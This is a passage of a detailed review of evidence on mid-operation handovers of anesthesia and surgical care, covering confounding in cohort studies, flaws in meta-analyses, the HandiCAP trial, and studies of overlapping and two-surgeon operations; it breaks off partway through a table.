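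Bloom and colleagues studied 5,937 heart operations from 2016 to 2021, of which 22% had at least one complete handover between attendings. The odds ratio for death was 1.15 (0.79 to 1.67) after one handover and 0.83 (0.36 to 1.90) after two or more. For major complications, the odds ratios were 0.95 (0.77 to 1.16) and 1.20 (0.82 to 1.76). Zou and colleagues, who tabulate these results, list no adjustments for the study.

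Bloom's estimate of 1.15 is the same as the risk ratio for death in New York's heart surgery registry, cited in the previous section as evidence of harm, so the two studies agree closely. Only the New York interval excludes 1, mostly because that study had 17 times as many patients.

### How a long operation can look like a harmful handover

The Ontario study of major surgery can be used to estimate how much of an apparent effect the length of surgery alone could create. Operations without a handover had a median length of 180 minutes. A quarter took less than 124 minutes and a quarter took more than 253. Operations with a handover had a median length of 275 minutes, and a quarter took more than 410.

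The first two columns of percentages in the table below come from those figures, with a smooth curve filling the gaps for the handover group. The risks in the last column are invented. They rise with the length of the operation and average 29%, the actual rate among Ontario patients without a handover. In this example, a handover has no effect on any patient.

| Length of operation | Share of patients without a handover | Share of patients with a handover | Risk of a bad outcome |
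|---|---|---|---|
| Under 124 minutes | 25% | 8% | 18% |
| 124 to 180 minutes | 25% | 15% | 24% |
| 180 to 253 minutes | 25% | 21% | 30% |
| Over 253 minutes | 25% | 56% | 44% |
| **Bad outcomes in the whole group** | **29%** | **36%** | |

The handover group does worse by 7 percentage points (a risk ratio of 1.24) only because more than half of its operations are in the longest duration band.

This does not explain away the Ontario result. The researchers there adjusted for the length of the operation in ten bands, and got similar results with a smooth curve. The gap of 6.8 points remained after adjustment. The example shows how large a distortion the adjustment has to remove, and why a raw comparison of operations with and without handovers is uninformative.

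Adjusting for length could also remove real harm if handovers themselves made operations longer. But a handover might plausibly add a few minutes, so it is unlikely to explain the difference of almost two hours at Emory.

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues suggest that differences in statistical adjustment are a major reason why published results disagree. These differences can't fully explain the disagreement, since nearly all the studies that found harm also adjusted for case length.

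### Definitions, staffing and the time of day

Dexter and colleagues have another explanation. They say that the studies of permanent handovers found harm, while the Vanderbilt study counted handovers and breaks together. If handovers harm patients and breaks help them, combining the two would give a ratio near 1. But Terekhov and colleagues reported separate odds ratios for the two, and the one for handovers was below 1. Hyder's Mayo Clinic study of small bowel surgery also counts against this explanation. According to Dexter and colleagues, its count of attendings could include short breaks, yet it found one of the highest ratios.

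Staffing is a more plausible explanation, at least for the difference between Ontario and the United States, but the evidence gives it little support. In an American care team, someone who knows the patient may stay when the attending leaves. If that protects patients, changing the whole team should be clearly worse than changing the attending alone. At Emory it was only slightly worse (1.12 against 1.05), a difference chance could easily produce. The type of in-room provider doesn't seem to matter much either. When Saager and colleagues matched cases staffed only by residents with cases staffed only by nurse anesthetists, the odds ratio was 1.00 (0.93 to 1.07). Staffing also can't explain why Vanderbilt's results differ from Cleveland's, because both hospitals use teams of attendings, residents and nurse anesthetists.

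The next table orders ten cohorts by adjusted ratio. The adjustments are those that Zou and colleagues list. The table omits Bloom's study and the later Ontario heart surgery study because Zou and colleagues list no adjustments for either.

| Cohort | Operations with a handover | Adjusted for start time? | Adjusted ratio, main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, children | 6.9% | Yes | 0.92 |
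| Vanderbilt | 7.9% | Yes | 0.96 per handover |
| Emory, attending changed | 21.3% | Evenings and weekends only | 1.05 |
| Cleveland | 39% | Yes | 1.08 per handover |
| Wake Forest | 40.4% | Yes | 1.09 |
| New York, heart surgery | 8.5% | Yes | 1.15 (deaths) |
| Ontario, major surgery | 1.9% | No | 1.23 |
| Peking University, chest surgery | 33.3% | No | 1.24 |
| One Ontario hospital, heart surgery | 6.7% | No | 1.43 (deaths) |
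| Mayo Clinic, bowel surgery | 43% | No | 1.44 per additional attending |

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues propose that hospitals with many handovers become good at them. The table gives this idea little support. The highest ratio comes from the hospital with the most handovers, and the two lowest come from hospitals where fewer than 8% of operations had a handover. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues also mention Emory's recovery room, where staff use a structured handover and a dedicated attending is on duty during the day. Good care there might catch problems that began with a handover in the operating room, but Emory has no way to test this. The hospitals did not require attendings to use any handover tool, and nobody recorded how often the other clinicians filled in the paper tool.

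The third column of the table shows that the ratio is 1.15 or less in every cohort that took some account of the start time, and 1.23 or more in every cohort that did not. This may be because operations that start late are more likely to include a handover and may also be riskier for other reasons, a problem that also complicates the Peking University study.

The pattern is only suggestive, because the ten studies measured different outcomes, and some estimated the effect of each handover while others estimated the effect of having any. Three of the four cohorts that did not account for start time are also the only three from outside the United States, so the pattern could reflect either start time or national differences in staffing. The fourth, from the Mayo Clinic, is American, but its estimate depends on very few complications. Reanalyzing the Ontario data with start time included would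 be a much better test.

None of this explains why the Vanderbilt and Cleveland studies disagree. They match on staffing, outcome, size and adjustments, and the Vanderbilt study was large enough to rule out the Cleveland estimate. The disagreement must come from something neither database recorded, such as how clinicians at the two hospitals hand over, why they do it, or how thoroughly each hospital codes its complications.

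### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The E-value gives a rough idea of how easily an unrecorded trait could explain a result. It is the smallest risk ratio that the trait must have with *both* the handover and the bad outcome, over and above everything already adjusted for, to produce the observed ratio when handovers do nothing. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

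The Ontario study of major surgery reported a risk ratio of 1.23 for its composite outcome and 1.45 for death.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.32) | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Death within 30 days | 1.45 (1.19 to 1.76) | 2.26 | 1.67 |

A hidden trait could therefore fully explain the composite result if it were about 1.8 times as common in operations with a handover and also made a bad outcome about 1.8 times as likely. For deaths, both figures would need to be about 2.3. The last column gives the smaller figure at which the result would no longer be statistically significant.

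A trait with a weaker link to either handovers or bad outcomes can still account for the ratio of 1.23 if its link to the other is stronger. For example, if late starts were five times as common among operations with a handover, they would need to raise the risk of a bad outcome by only about 30%. The Ontario researchers did not adjust for start time, so this is a real possibility.

General frailty is a less likely explanation. The Ontario data lacked the physical status score that anesthesiologists assign before surgery, and that score predicts death well. But at Emory, patients in the sickest categories made up 12.0% of those with a complete handover and 9.3% of the rest, a ratio of only 1.3. Adjusting for the score, age and sex together barely changed the Emory result.

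The most worrying possible confounder is trouble during the operation, such as a torn artery, which both prolongs surgery and harms the patient. The E-value assumes the conditions under which a confounder biases the result most, so a rarer confounder would need stronger links to both handovers and bad outcomes. If serious trouble tripled the risk of a bad outcome and occurred in 10% of operations without a handover, it would have to occur in 24% of operations with a handover to produce a ratio of 1.23. If it quadrupled the risk of death, it would have to occur in about 30% to produce a ratio of 1.45.

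A confounder would have to reach these figures among operations of similar length, type and urgency, which is harder. The composite result still looks fragile, but explaining away the result for deaths would take a rather strong confounder, or several working together. Weaker confounding could explain the smaller ratios from Cleveland and Wake Forest, 1.08 and 1.09, which have E-values of about 1.4 when treated as risk ratios.

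### Two meta-analyses that probably pooled the wrong numbers

Zou and colleagues published the most recent meta-analysis of anesthesia handovers in June 2026. They combined the results of eight studies, including one randomized trial, into a weighted average and reported that a handover raises the risk of death or complications by 44% (ratio 1.44, 1.23 to 1.69). They describe this ratio as adjusted.

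The pooled ratio of 1.44 is hard to explain, because a weighted average cannot be higher than its highest input. For their main outcomes, the eight studies reported adjusted ratios of 0.89 (the trial), 0.92 (St. Louis), 0.96 (Vanderbilt), 1.05 (Emory), 1.08 (Cleveland), 1.09 (Wake Forest), 1.23 (Ontario) and 1.44 (the Mayo Clinic). The pooled ratio equals the highest of these, which comes from the smallest study, with 927 patients.

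Crude figures fit much better. Without adjustment, the risk ratio for any handover was 1.48 in Ontario, 1.47 at Emory and about 1.55 in Cleveland. Zou and colleagues do not state which numbers they entered for each study, but the most likely explanation is that they calculated the ratios from raw counts of patients and events. Their pooled result for deaths, 1.49, has the same problem. Their table contains only one higher adjusted ratio for death in hospital or within 30 days, the 1.50 for heart surgery in Sun and colleagues' study.

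A standard random-effects average of the eight adjusted ratios is about 1.07 (1.01 to 1.13). This figure is rough because it mixes the effect of each handover with the effect of any handover, but it suggests an increase of around 7%, compared with 44% in the published result.

An earlier meta-analysis, from 2020, has the same flaw. It pooled the Ontario, Cleveland, Mayo Clinic and Vanderbilt studies and found a risk ratio of 1.40 (1.19 to 1.65). Where a study had analyzed the number of handovers, the reviewers grouped all patients with at least one handover and compared their events with those of patients who had none. This discarded the original researchers' adjustments, including the one for length of the operation. The reviewers did call this analysis exploratory. The agreement between 1.40 and 1.44 doesn't make either figure more reliable, because both include the distortion shown in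 the worked example above.

The checks that Zou and colleagues ran would not have caught the problem. They removed one study at a time and found that the result barely changed, but this can only detect a single outlying study, not an error shared by most of them. They also gave all 13 cohorts eight stars out of nine for quality, with full marks for the comparability of the patients, even though they list no adjustments for Bloom's study. The paper also contains copying errors, such as the Vanderbilt odds ratio, which appears in its table as 0.975, with two digits swapped.

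Even with the right inputs, an average would have limited meaning because the studies disagree so much. I², the usual measure of this disagreement, is the estimated share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Zou and colleagues report an I² of 97.6% for their composite outcome, and the 2020 review reported 98%. The eight adjusted ratios give about 82%, which is still high.

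A high I² means that there is no single effect for the average to estimate. The differences between studies may still be modest, because chance plays such a small part in studies of 100,000 patients that even modest differences push I² toward 100%. The interval of 1.23 to 1.69 describes uncertainty about the mean across these particular studies, not the effect of a handover at any one hospital. Based on the published figures, the ratio at a new hospital would probably fall between very roughly 0.8 and 2.6. With the adjusted ratios, the range is about 0.9 to 1.3, so a hospital could reasonably expect anything from a small benefit to a harm as large as Ontario's.

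O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use this kind of analysis to assess their own practice, but few hospitals perform enough operations to get a clear answer. Emory's four years of data were consistent with anything from an 8% fall in the odds of a bad outcome to a 19% rise.

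## The randomized trial of anesthesia handover

HandiCAP is the only randomized trial that has compared handing over anesthesia care with not handing it over. Zou and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2025 and found no other. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality, Readmission, or Postoperative Complications Among Adults* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) reported that bad outcomes were slightly less common with a handover than without one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the cohort studies, the trial assigned handovers at random, so operations that went wrong and ran late could not be concentrated in the handover group.

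### How the trial worked

Between June 2019 and June 2021, twelve German hospitals enrolled adults who needed major surgery expected to last at least two hours. All were in class III (severe illness) or IV (illness that constantly threatens life) of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status scale. 97% were in class III, and the mean age was 66.

Melanie Meersch-Dini of University Hospital Münster, who led the trial, had planned to run it at three hospitals. In a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials, she said that the third failed to get ethics approval and that other centers can't be expected to recruit patients as fast as the one that starts a trial. She ended up needing 12 hospitals, and the trial ran partly during the COVID pandemic.

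A central system assigned 908 patients to a complete handover and 909 to no handover. In Germany, a trainee or specialist anesthesiologist stays in the room with the patient while an attending supervises three or four operating rooms. The handovers in HandiCAP were apparently between these in-room anesthesiologists. The attending knew each patient's assignment and presumably stayed in charge.

Half of the first handovers happened within 144 minutes of the start of anesthesia, and a quarter came after 213 minutes. The median anesthetic lasted 267 minutes, so the replacement typically had about two hours of the case left. None of the hospitals used a standardized handover protocol. Meersch-Dini's team told them what information to pass on but let them do it in their usual way.

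### Results

The composite outcome was death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days. The trial's registration, republished on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Impact of Handover of Anesthesia Care on Adverse Postoperative Outcomes (HandiCAP)*, lists 15 such complications, ranging from cardiac arrest and stroke to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers had expected handovers to increase the risk.

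| Outcome within 30 days | Handover | No handover | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 268 of 891 (30.1%) | 284 of 881 (32.2%) | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |
| Death | 19 of 889 (2.1%) | 30 of 873 (3.4%) | 0.61 (0.34 to 1.10) |
| Readmission | 115 of 888 (13.0%) | 136 of 872 (15.6%) | 0.80 (0.61 to 1.05) |
| Serious complication | 195 of 890 (21.9%) | 189 of 874 (21.6%) | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |

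Meersch and colleagues give the difference in the composite as −2.5 percentage points (−6.8 to 1.9), but the raw percentages differ by 2.2 points. The discrepancy probably comes from adjustment for the type of surgery and the patient's cardiac risk, which Zou and colleagues list for the trial. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the 19 secondary outcomes, which included the parts of the composite and the time patients spent in intensive care and in hospital.

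The lower death rate in the handover group is probably due to chance. The two groups had 49 deaths in total, and a difference at least this large would occur about one time in nine if handovers had no effect. Complications were equally common in both groups, but if handovers prevented more than a third of deaths, they would presumably also prevent some strokes, infections or cardiac arrests.

Missing data are not a serious problem. The composite analysis lacks 17 patients from the handover group and 28 from the other. Even if all 17 had a bad outcome and none of the 28 did, the two groups would have had almost the same rate, about 31%.

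Surgery lasted about equally long in both groups of the trial, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. This makes it much more likely that the very long operations in the cohort studies' handover groups led to the handovers than that they resulted from them.

### What the trial excludes

The Ontario study of major surgery used a similar composite outcome, and its patients without a handover had a bad outcome nearly as often (29%) as those in HandiCAP (32%). The absolute differences between patients with and without a handover can therefore reasonably be compared across the two studies.

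| Outcome within 30 days | HandiCAP difference in points (95% interval) | Ontario adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) | 6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) |
| Death | −1.3 (−2.8 to 0.2) | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.0) |
| Readmission | −2.7 (−5.9 to 0.6) | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) |
| Serious complication | 0.3 (−3.6 to 4.1) | 5.8 (3.6 to 7.9) |

The two confidence intervals for the composite outcome do not overlap. If handovers had the same effect in both places and both studies measured it without bias, chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in 10,000 times. HandiCAP therefore excludes an average harm as large as the one reported from Ontario for the kind of patient and handover in the trial. At the 95% level, it excludes an increase of more than 1.9 percentage points, or one extra bad outcome per 53 handovers.

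HandiCAP found no significant difference, but a trial of its size does not exclude a smaller harm. The Wake Forest odds ratio of 1.09 would add about 1.9 percentage points at HandiCAP's event rate, which is at the edge of the trial's confidence interval. The Cleveland estimate of 0.4 to 0.8 points per handover is well inside the interval, although the Cleveland patients had a much lower baseline risk.

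The limit of 1.9 points also depends partly on readmissions, which were less common in the handover group. This was probably luck, since there is no obvious reason why a change of anesthesiologist would prevent readmissions. For complications alone, the trial's interval extends to an increase of 4.1 points, or one extra complication per 24 handovers. That interval slightly overlaps Ontario's but excludes Ontario's central estimate of 5.8. If the main harm from lost information is complications, the trial is less reassuring than the composite suggests.

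The result for deaths is also fragile because a few more deaths could have changed it. The trial's interval ends at 0.2 points, below the whole Ontario interval, but three more deaths in the handover group would have made the intervals overlap, and eight more would have put Ontario's estimate of 1.2 points inside the trial's interval. If both groups had had the same death rate, the trial's interval would have been about −1.5 to 1.5 points, which includes the Ontario estimate.

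The trial could also have missed a real effect if some patients did not get the care they were assigned. An operation might finish before the planned handover, or an anesthesiologist in the no-handover group might fall ill. If a share *c* of each group gets the other group's care, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − 2*c*) times the true one. With one patient in ten crossing over in each group, the upper limit of 1.9 points becomes 2.4. It would reach 6.8 only if more than a third of each group crossed over. Occasional crossovers therefore cannot explain the gap between the trial and the Ontario estimate, but they could hide a modest harm.

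### How many patients a trial of deaths would need

A rise of one percentage point in deaths would matter a great deal to patients, but HandiCAP was much too small to detect it reliably. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with a handover. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across both groups in HandiCAP, 2.8% of patients died. With p₁ = 0.028 and p₂ = 0.038, n is about 5,000, so the whole trial needs about 10,000 patients.

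The same formula gives the size of trial needed for other effects. For a 90% chance of detection, the factor is 10.5.

| Rise to detect | Total patients, 80% chance | Total patients, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2.8% to 3.8% | 10,000 | 13,400 |
| Deaths, 2.8% to 3.3% | 37,000 | 50,000 |
| Composite, 32% to 38.8% (Ontario's 6.8 points) | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| Composite, 32% to 33% | 69,000 | 92,000 |

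With 1,772 patients, HandiCAP was about the right size to test the Ontario estimate for the composite outcome, but it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point rise in deaths. At its pace of about 900 patients a year, a trial of 10,000 would take 11 years. If one in ten patients in each group crossed over to the other, the trial would need almost 16,000 patients to keep the same power.

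The composite in the last row requires more patients because it is a more common outcome. For a rise of the same size in percentage points, a trial needs more patients when the outcome is common, because the number of events varies more by chance. Researchers choose composites to need fewer patients, and this works when a handover raises all of the composite's parts, because the total rise is then larger.

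### Objections and replies

JAMA, which published the trial, printed two letters about it in November 2022, both titled *Outcomes From Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care*. Jones, Sun and Brenner (2022) wrote one, and Vannucci, Greenberg and Weinger (2022) wrote the other. Philip Jones and Louise Sun led the two large Ontario studies that the trial seemed to contradict. Meersch, Sessler and Zarbock (2022) answered both letters in *Outcomes From Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care-Reply*.

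Random assignment removes confounding, but it also means that handovers did not depend on whether the first anesthesiologist was tired. The typical outgoing anesthesiologist had been on the case for less than two and a half hours. Few of those who stayed can have been exhausted by the case either, since three-quarters of the anesthetics ended within 351 minutes. Some may have been tired from earlier work, but the trial did not select for fatigue, so HandiCAP mostly compares care by one reasonably fresh anesthesiologist with care by two.

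This limits what the trial can show about fatigue, but it makes the trial a fairly good test of whether lost information harms patients. Replacing a fresh clinician loses the usual amount of information, with little benefit from rest to offset the harm. If that harm were large, the trial should have detected it. This is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that wants to send a tired anesthesiologist home, provided that the tired clinician can still give a decent account of the case and the replacement is rested.

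However, an early handover may be easier than a late one. There is less to pass on after two hours than after eight, and an attending who knows a handover is due can wait for a calm moment, whereas a shift can end in the middle of a hemorrhage. The trial also excluded night and weekend surgery, and Meersch-Dini considers it an open question whether handovers are harmful at those hours, when fatigue and stress may matter more.

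HandiCAP's results may differ from those in Ontario because the trial probably included few difficult daytime cases that ran into the evening. The lack of night cases can't easily explain the difference, because the Ontario heart surgery study linked handovers to deaths only in cases that started during the day.

Clinicians may also have behaved better because they knew that researchers were watching. A delegate asked Meersch-Dini about this at the 2022 congress of the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care. According to the society's report, she said that the in-room anesthesiologists did not know which patients were in the study, but the supervising attendings had to know in order to carry out the assignments. Zhang and colleagues' objection that the anesthesiologists knew each patient's group is therefore true of the attendings but not, by her account, of the people giving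 and receiving the handovers.

Some in-room anesthesiologists may have guessed, especially if a colleague relieved them at an odd hour. The instructions about what to pass on could also have made handovers better than usual, even without a formal protocol. In that case, the trial shows the effect of handovers done with slightly more care than normal, which hospitals could copy cheaply.

Zou and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias in "allocation concealment" because the supervisors knew the assignments. This seems to be the wrong label. Allocation concealment means that the person enrolling a patient cannot foresee the patient's group, and central randomization is a standard way to achieve it. Supervisors who learn the assignment afterwards create a different risk of bias, because they may check more often on patients who have just changed anesthesiologists.

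Extra supervision could hide a small harm, but it would have to be very effective to hide a large one. If handovers would otherwise have raised the rate of bad outcomes from 32% to 39%, the attendings would have had to prevent about one in six of the bad outcomes in the handover group while covering three or four rooms. Biased assessment of outcomes is less of a concern, because a copy of the registration by Syfrah (2019) states that the assessors did not know the assignments, and deaths require little judgment to identify.

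The objection about generalizing from one country is stronger. Syfrah lists 11 of the trial's hospitals, nine of them in one German state, North Rhine-Westphalia. They include both community and university hospitals, but they share a staffing system in which a supervising physician can stay when the in-room anesthesiologist leaves. In Ontario, the replacement usually has no such colleague to ask. Meersch-Dini herself asked whether the results apply to other patients and health systems.

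American care teams resemble German ones more closely, and the large American cohorts of adult noncardiac surgery mostly found small effects or none. Supervision may therefore protect patients in both countries, but the trial cannot rule out that confounding is instead stronger in Ontario.

HandiCAP also enrolled only patients who were scheduled for surgery and well enough to give informed consent. The trial gives little information about urgent operations, which made up much of the Ontario handover group, or about people in class IV, who were at most 3% of participants.

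### Later trials

A larger trial under way in Houston is testing a handover tool built into the electronic health record. According to a registration that Syfrah (2024) republishes, Aubrey Samost-Williams and colleagues at the University of Texas plan to include 4,500 adults who each have at least one permanent anesthesia handover during noncardiac surgery. Half of the trial uses the tool, and the other half is usual care. Because every patient has a handover, the trial can show whether the tool helps but has no comparison group for testing whether handovers themselves do harm.

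The trial randomly assigns hospital floors instead of individual patients. The operating rooms are on two floors, and a new random draw every four weeks decides which floor uses the tool. This makes it much easier to include thousands of patients, but anesthesiologists who learn better habits from the tool may keep them when they work without it. Yaster and colleagues quote a warning about this problem from the Wake Forest researchers, who recommended assigning whole institutions instead. The Houston registration, last updated in October 2025, lists the trial as recruiting, with completion expected at the end of May 2026.

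Decentrialz's *Anesthesia-handover Checklist and Perioperative Outcomes in Elderly* describes a completed study by Peking University First Hospital of a handover checklist for patients aged 65 and over. The hospital planned to include 1,440 patients but, according to trials.co, did not assign them at random.

The Houston plan would include about 3,000 patients a year in one hospital, more than three times as many as HandiCAP enrolled per year across twelve hospitals. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 patients would take between three and four years, or somewhat longer if it assigned whole floors, because patients treated on the same floor in the same month tend to have similar outcomes. Staffing is the harder problem, because a hospital can switch a computer tool on and off by the month, but a trial with a no-handover group needs anesthesiologists who will stay until the operation ends, however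 late that is.

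## Handovers of surgeons and scrub staff

Surgeons normally stay until the operation ends, so there is almost no direct evidence on what happens when one surgeon replaces another. No published cohort study appears to compare patients whose attending surgeon handed over completely with patients whose surgeon stayed. The closest evidence comes from operations that surgeons share in other ways and from handovers between operating-room nurses or technicians.

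Surgeons rarely hand over to another surgeon during a procedure, according to *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes*, Lawson Health Research Institute's news release about the Ontario study of major surgery. *Interprofessional teamwork in the trauma setting*, a review of research on teams, describes 399 laparoscopic (keyhole) operations in which the surgeon and the anesthesiologist normally stayed throughout, but the nurses often did not. Most had two scrub nurses, one after the other, and nearly a quarter had three to five.

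Even a large cohort study of surgeon handovers would be hard to interpret. A surgeon may hand over midway because of illness, but may also do so because the operation is going badly and a more experienced colleague is needed. Confounding by indication would therefore probably be much worse than in studies of anesthesiologist handovers, many of which happen because a shift has ended.

### Why a surgeon is harder to replace

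A replacement anesthesiologist can learn much about the case from the monitors and the anesthesia record, which show blood pressure and the drugs and fluids given since the start. Surgery has no equivalent record, so a replacement surgeon has to work from the tissue itself, which no longer looks as it did on the scan. The surgeon must work out which vessels have already been tied, and whether a cord of tissue is scar or something that must not be cut.

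Surgeons learn some things by touch, such as how firmly the bowel holds a stitch or where a tumor seems to end. Anesthesiologists have this kind of knowledge too, such as the finger movement Philip Jones needed to place a breathing tube, but they rely on it less. Keyhole surgery may be somewhat easier to hand over, because the camera shows everyone in the room the same view.

Surgeons also differ about what to do. *Surgeon agreement at the time of handover, a prospective cohort study* covers handovers between surgeons on the ward and describes differences of opinion as an inevitable result of different training and experience. The new surgeon can often change the plan on the ward, but during an operation the first surgeon may have already removed the tissue that the second would have used for the repair.

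Replacing a surgeon during an operation also raises a problem of consent, because patients often agree to an operation by a particular surgeon and cannot agree to a different one while unconscious. Kao (1999) is a teaching case in medical ethics about substituting one surgeon for another. A hospital can partly solve this problem by naming a possible replacement beforehand, but it needs to have another surgeon who can do the operation. A general anesthesiologist can take over most cases, whereas a hospital may employ only one or two surgeons who perform a particular rare operation.

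These obstacles are smaller when the handover falls between two distinct stages of an operation. In some cancer surgery, one team removes the tumor and plastic surgeons then reconstruct the area. The second team has its own task and plan, and does not have to finish a dissection that another surgeon started.

### A fresh team to close the wound

The closest thing to a test of surgeon replacement is *Impact of changing the surgical team for wound closure* (Salm, Chapalley and colleagues, 2020), which studied abdominal surgery at the University Hospital of Bern. Salm and colleagues suspected that tired surgeons treat closing the wound as a routine chore after the real work. For nine months in 2016, the main team closed the abdomen as usual. For another nine months in 2017 and 2018, a second team of a fully qualified surgeon and a resident was supposed to take over for the closure.

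The researchers matched 72 patients whose wounds a fresh team had closed with 72 from the earlier period, based on sex, weight, general health, urgency, and the type and length of the operation. Within 30 days, 7 patients (10%) in the fresh-team group had an infection at the surgical site, compared with 15 (21%) in the other group. The difference was 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 23 points fewer infections with a fresh team to half a point more. Procedures to treat an infection, such as drainage or reopening the wound, were clearly less common with a fresh team (2 against 14 in the paper's text, 1 against 12 in its table).

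Better stitching is a doubtful explanation for the result. Infections deep inside the abdomen accounted for five of the eight fewer infections in the fresh-team group, and the way a surgeon sews up the abdominal wall should have little effect on those. The groups also differed in ways the matching did not cover. In the earlier group, 61% of patients had previously had open abdominal surgery, compared with 29% in the fresh-team group, and scar tissue from previous surgery makes an operation harder. Diabetes, malnutrition and contaminated wounds were also more common in the earlier group, although each of those differences could be due to chance.

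The infection rate with a fresh team was about half the usual rate both in operations under three hours (7% against 15%) and in longer ones (13% against 29%). If the benefit came from replacing tired surgeons, it should be proportionally larger after long operations, so fatigue does not obviously explain the result. A simpler possibility is that the fresh team arrived in clean gloves and gowns, whereas the main team did not routinely change theirs.

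The study shows how hard it is to arrange a fresh closing team. Salm and colleagues included 1,069 patients from the first nine months but only 123 from the second nine, because the closing team, some of whose members came from other operations, was so often late or unavailable. The 123 patients were therefore treated when the hospital had surgeons to spare, which might itself have helped them.

Closing an abdomen is also one of the easiest parts of an operation to hand over, because the main surgeon has finished and the technique is standard. The Bern result gives no reason to think that replacing a surgeon at that point is dangerous, but it provides very little evidence about a handover two hours earlier.

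### Overlapping surgery

In overlapping surgery, a surgeon does the critical part of one operation and moves to the next while the first is still under way. Junior surgeons, residents and physician assistants complete the first, according to Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe* (2019). *Ethics in the operating room*, a literature review, lists these arguments for the practice: operating rooms stand idle for less time, more patients get access to sought-after surgeons, and trainees learn to do more under supervision. The risks it lists include less experienced people operating and the lead surgeon losing focus.

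*Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) reports that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston paid more than $33 million in settlements over the practice, without admitting liability.

Sun, Mello and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Overlapping Surgery with Perioperative Outcomes*, compared 8,224 overlapping operations with about 58,000 others performed at eight centers between 2010 and 2018. (Eric Sun led this study; Louise Sun led the one on heart surgery in Ontario.) The operations were hip and knee replacements, spine surgery, heart bypass grafts and brain surgery. An operation counted as overlapping if another of the surgeon's operations was under way for at least an hour of it, or for all of it if it lasted less than an hour.

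| | Overlapping | Not overlapping | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital, all patients | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.7) |
| Complications, all patients | 12.8% | 11.8% | 0.9 points (−0.1 to 1.9) |
| Deaths in hospital, high-risk patients | 5.8% | 4.7% | 1.2 points (0.1 to 2.2) |
| Complications, high-risk patients | 29.2% | 27.0% | 2.3 points (0.3 to 4.3) |
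| Length of surgery | 204 minutes | 173 minutes | 30 minutes (24 to 37) |

The first two rows don't fully support "mostly safe." The confidence interval for deaths among all patients extends to an increase of 0.7 percentage points, which would be over 40% more deaths than the 1.6% without overlap. Among high-risk patients, the central estimate is one extra death for every 83 overlapping operations, but the interval only just excludes zero. Eric Sun and colleagues followed patients only until they left the hospital, so they could not count infections that appeared at home.

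In *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Increased Risk for Complications Following Hip Surgery*, Ravi, Pincus and colleagues (2018) found that overlapping operations in Ontario had more complications than matched ones without overlap. They used records from 2009 to 2014 and defined overlap as more than 30 minutes. Overlap occurred in 960 of 38,008 hip fracture operations and 1,560 of 52,869 hip replacements, or about 3% overall (Healio, 2017). In hip fracture surgery, every 10 extra minutes of overlap raised the odds of a complication by 7%, which compounds to 50% for an hour. Ravi and colleagues concluded that surgeons should tell patients about overlap when seeking consent.

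In the two studies, as in those of anesthesia handovers, the practice is rarer in Ontario and appears more harmful there. Its rarity may again mean that a larger share of overlapping surgery in Ontario happens on days when the schedule has broken down. The US government's patient-safety site summarizes the Ontario study and contrasts it with a study of brain and spine surgery at one hospital that found no difference in safety.

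The definition of overlap is also a problem in both studies, because an operation that runs long is more likely to overlap with the surgeon's next one, and to do so for longer. Difficult operations that created the overlap could therefore explain some of the 30 extra minutes in the American study and some of the increase in risk per minute of overlap in the Ontario one.

Overlapping surgery differs from a complete handover because the lead surgeon does the critical part of the operation and stays responsible. The junior surgeon is usually there for the whole operation, so little information is lost, but is less experienced than the lead surgeon. Any harm could come from that inexperience or from the patient waiting under anesthesia while the lead surgeon finishes another operation. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient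 Outcomes*, objected that a study of 87,000 operations did not show what was done during the overlap or how well trained the people doing it were.

Evidence on trainees suggests that dividing an operation between surgeons does not necessarily harm patients. *Postoperative outcomes in oesophagectomy with trainee involvement* covers the removal of the esophagus, a long operation with one phase in the abdomen and another in the chest. Death rates within 90 days were similar whether trainees completed both phases, one or neither. Serious leaks or tissue death at the repair were more common when trainees completed neither phase (14.0%, against 6.3% to 11.6% in the other groups), most likely because senior surgeons kept the hardest cases.

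### Two surgeons from the start

If two attending surgeons operate together, either can carry on when the other tires, and neither has to learn the case halfway through. This would be the safest way to replace a surgeon, but the hospital has to pay both surgeons for the whole operation. Researchers have mostly asked whether the second surgeon saves enough time to justify the expense.

*Two Surgeons Are Faster than One* (Saltvig and Giordano, 2026) compared breast reductions over 20 years at a Finnish hospital. *Single Surgeon versus Co-Surgeons in Primary Total Joint Arthroplasty* (Frenkel Rutenberg, Vitenberg and colleagues, 2022) studied hip and knee replacements in Israel. *Dual Surgeon Operating in Reverse Geometry Total Shoulder Replacement* is a small study of one type of shoulder operation.

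| Operation | Patients | Minutes, one surgeon | Minutes, two surgeons | Complications, one surgeon | Complications, two surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast reduction | 1,716 | 136 | 120 | 11.2% | 13.1% |
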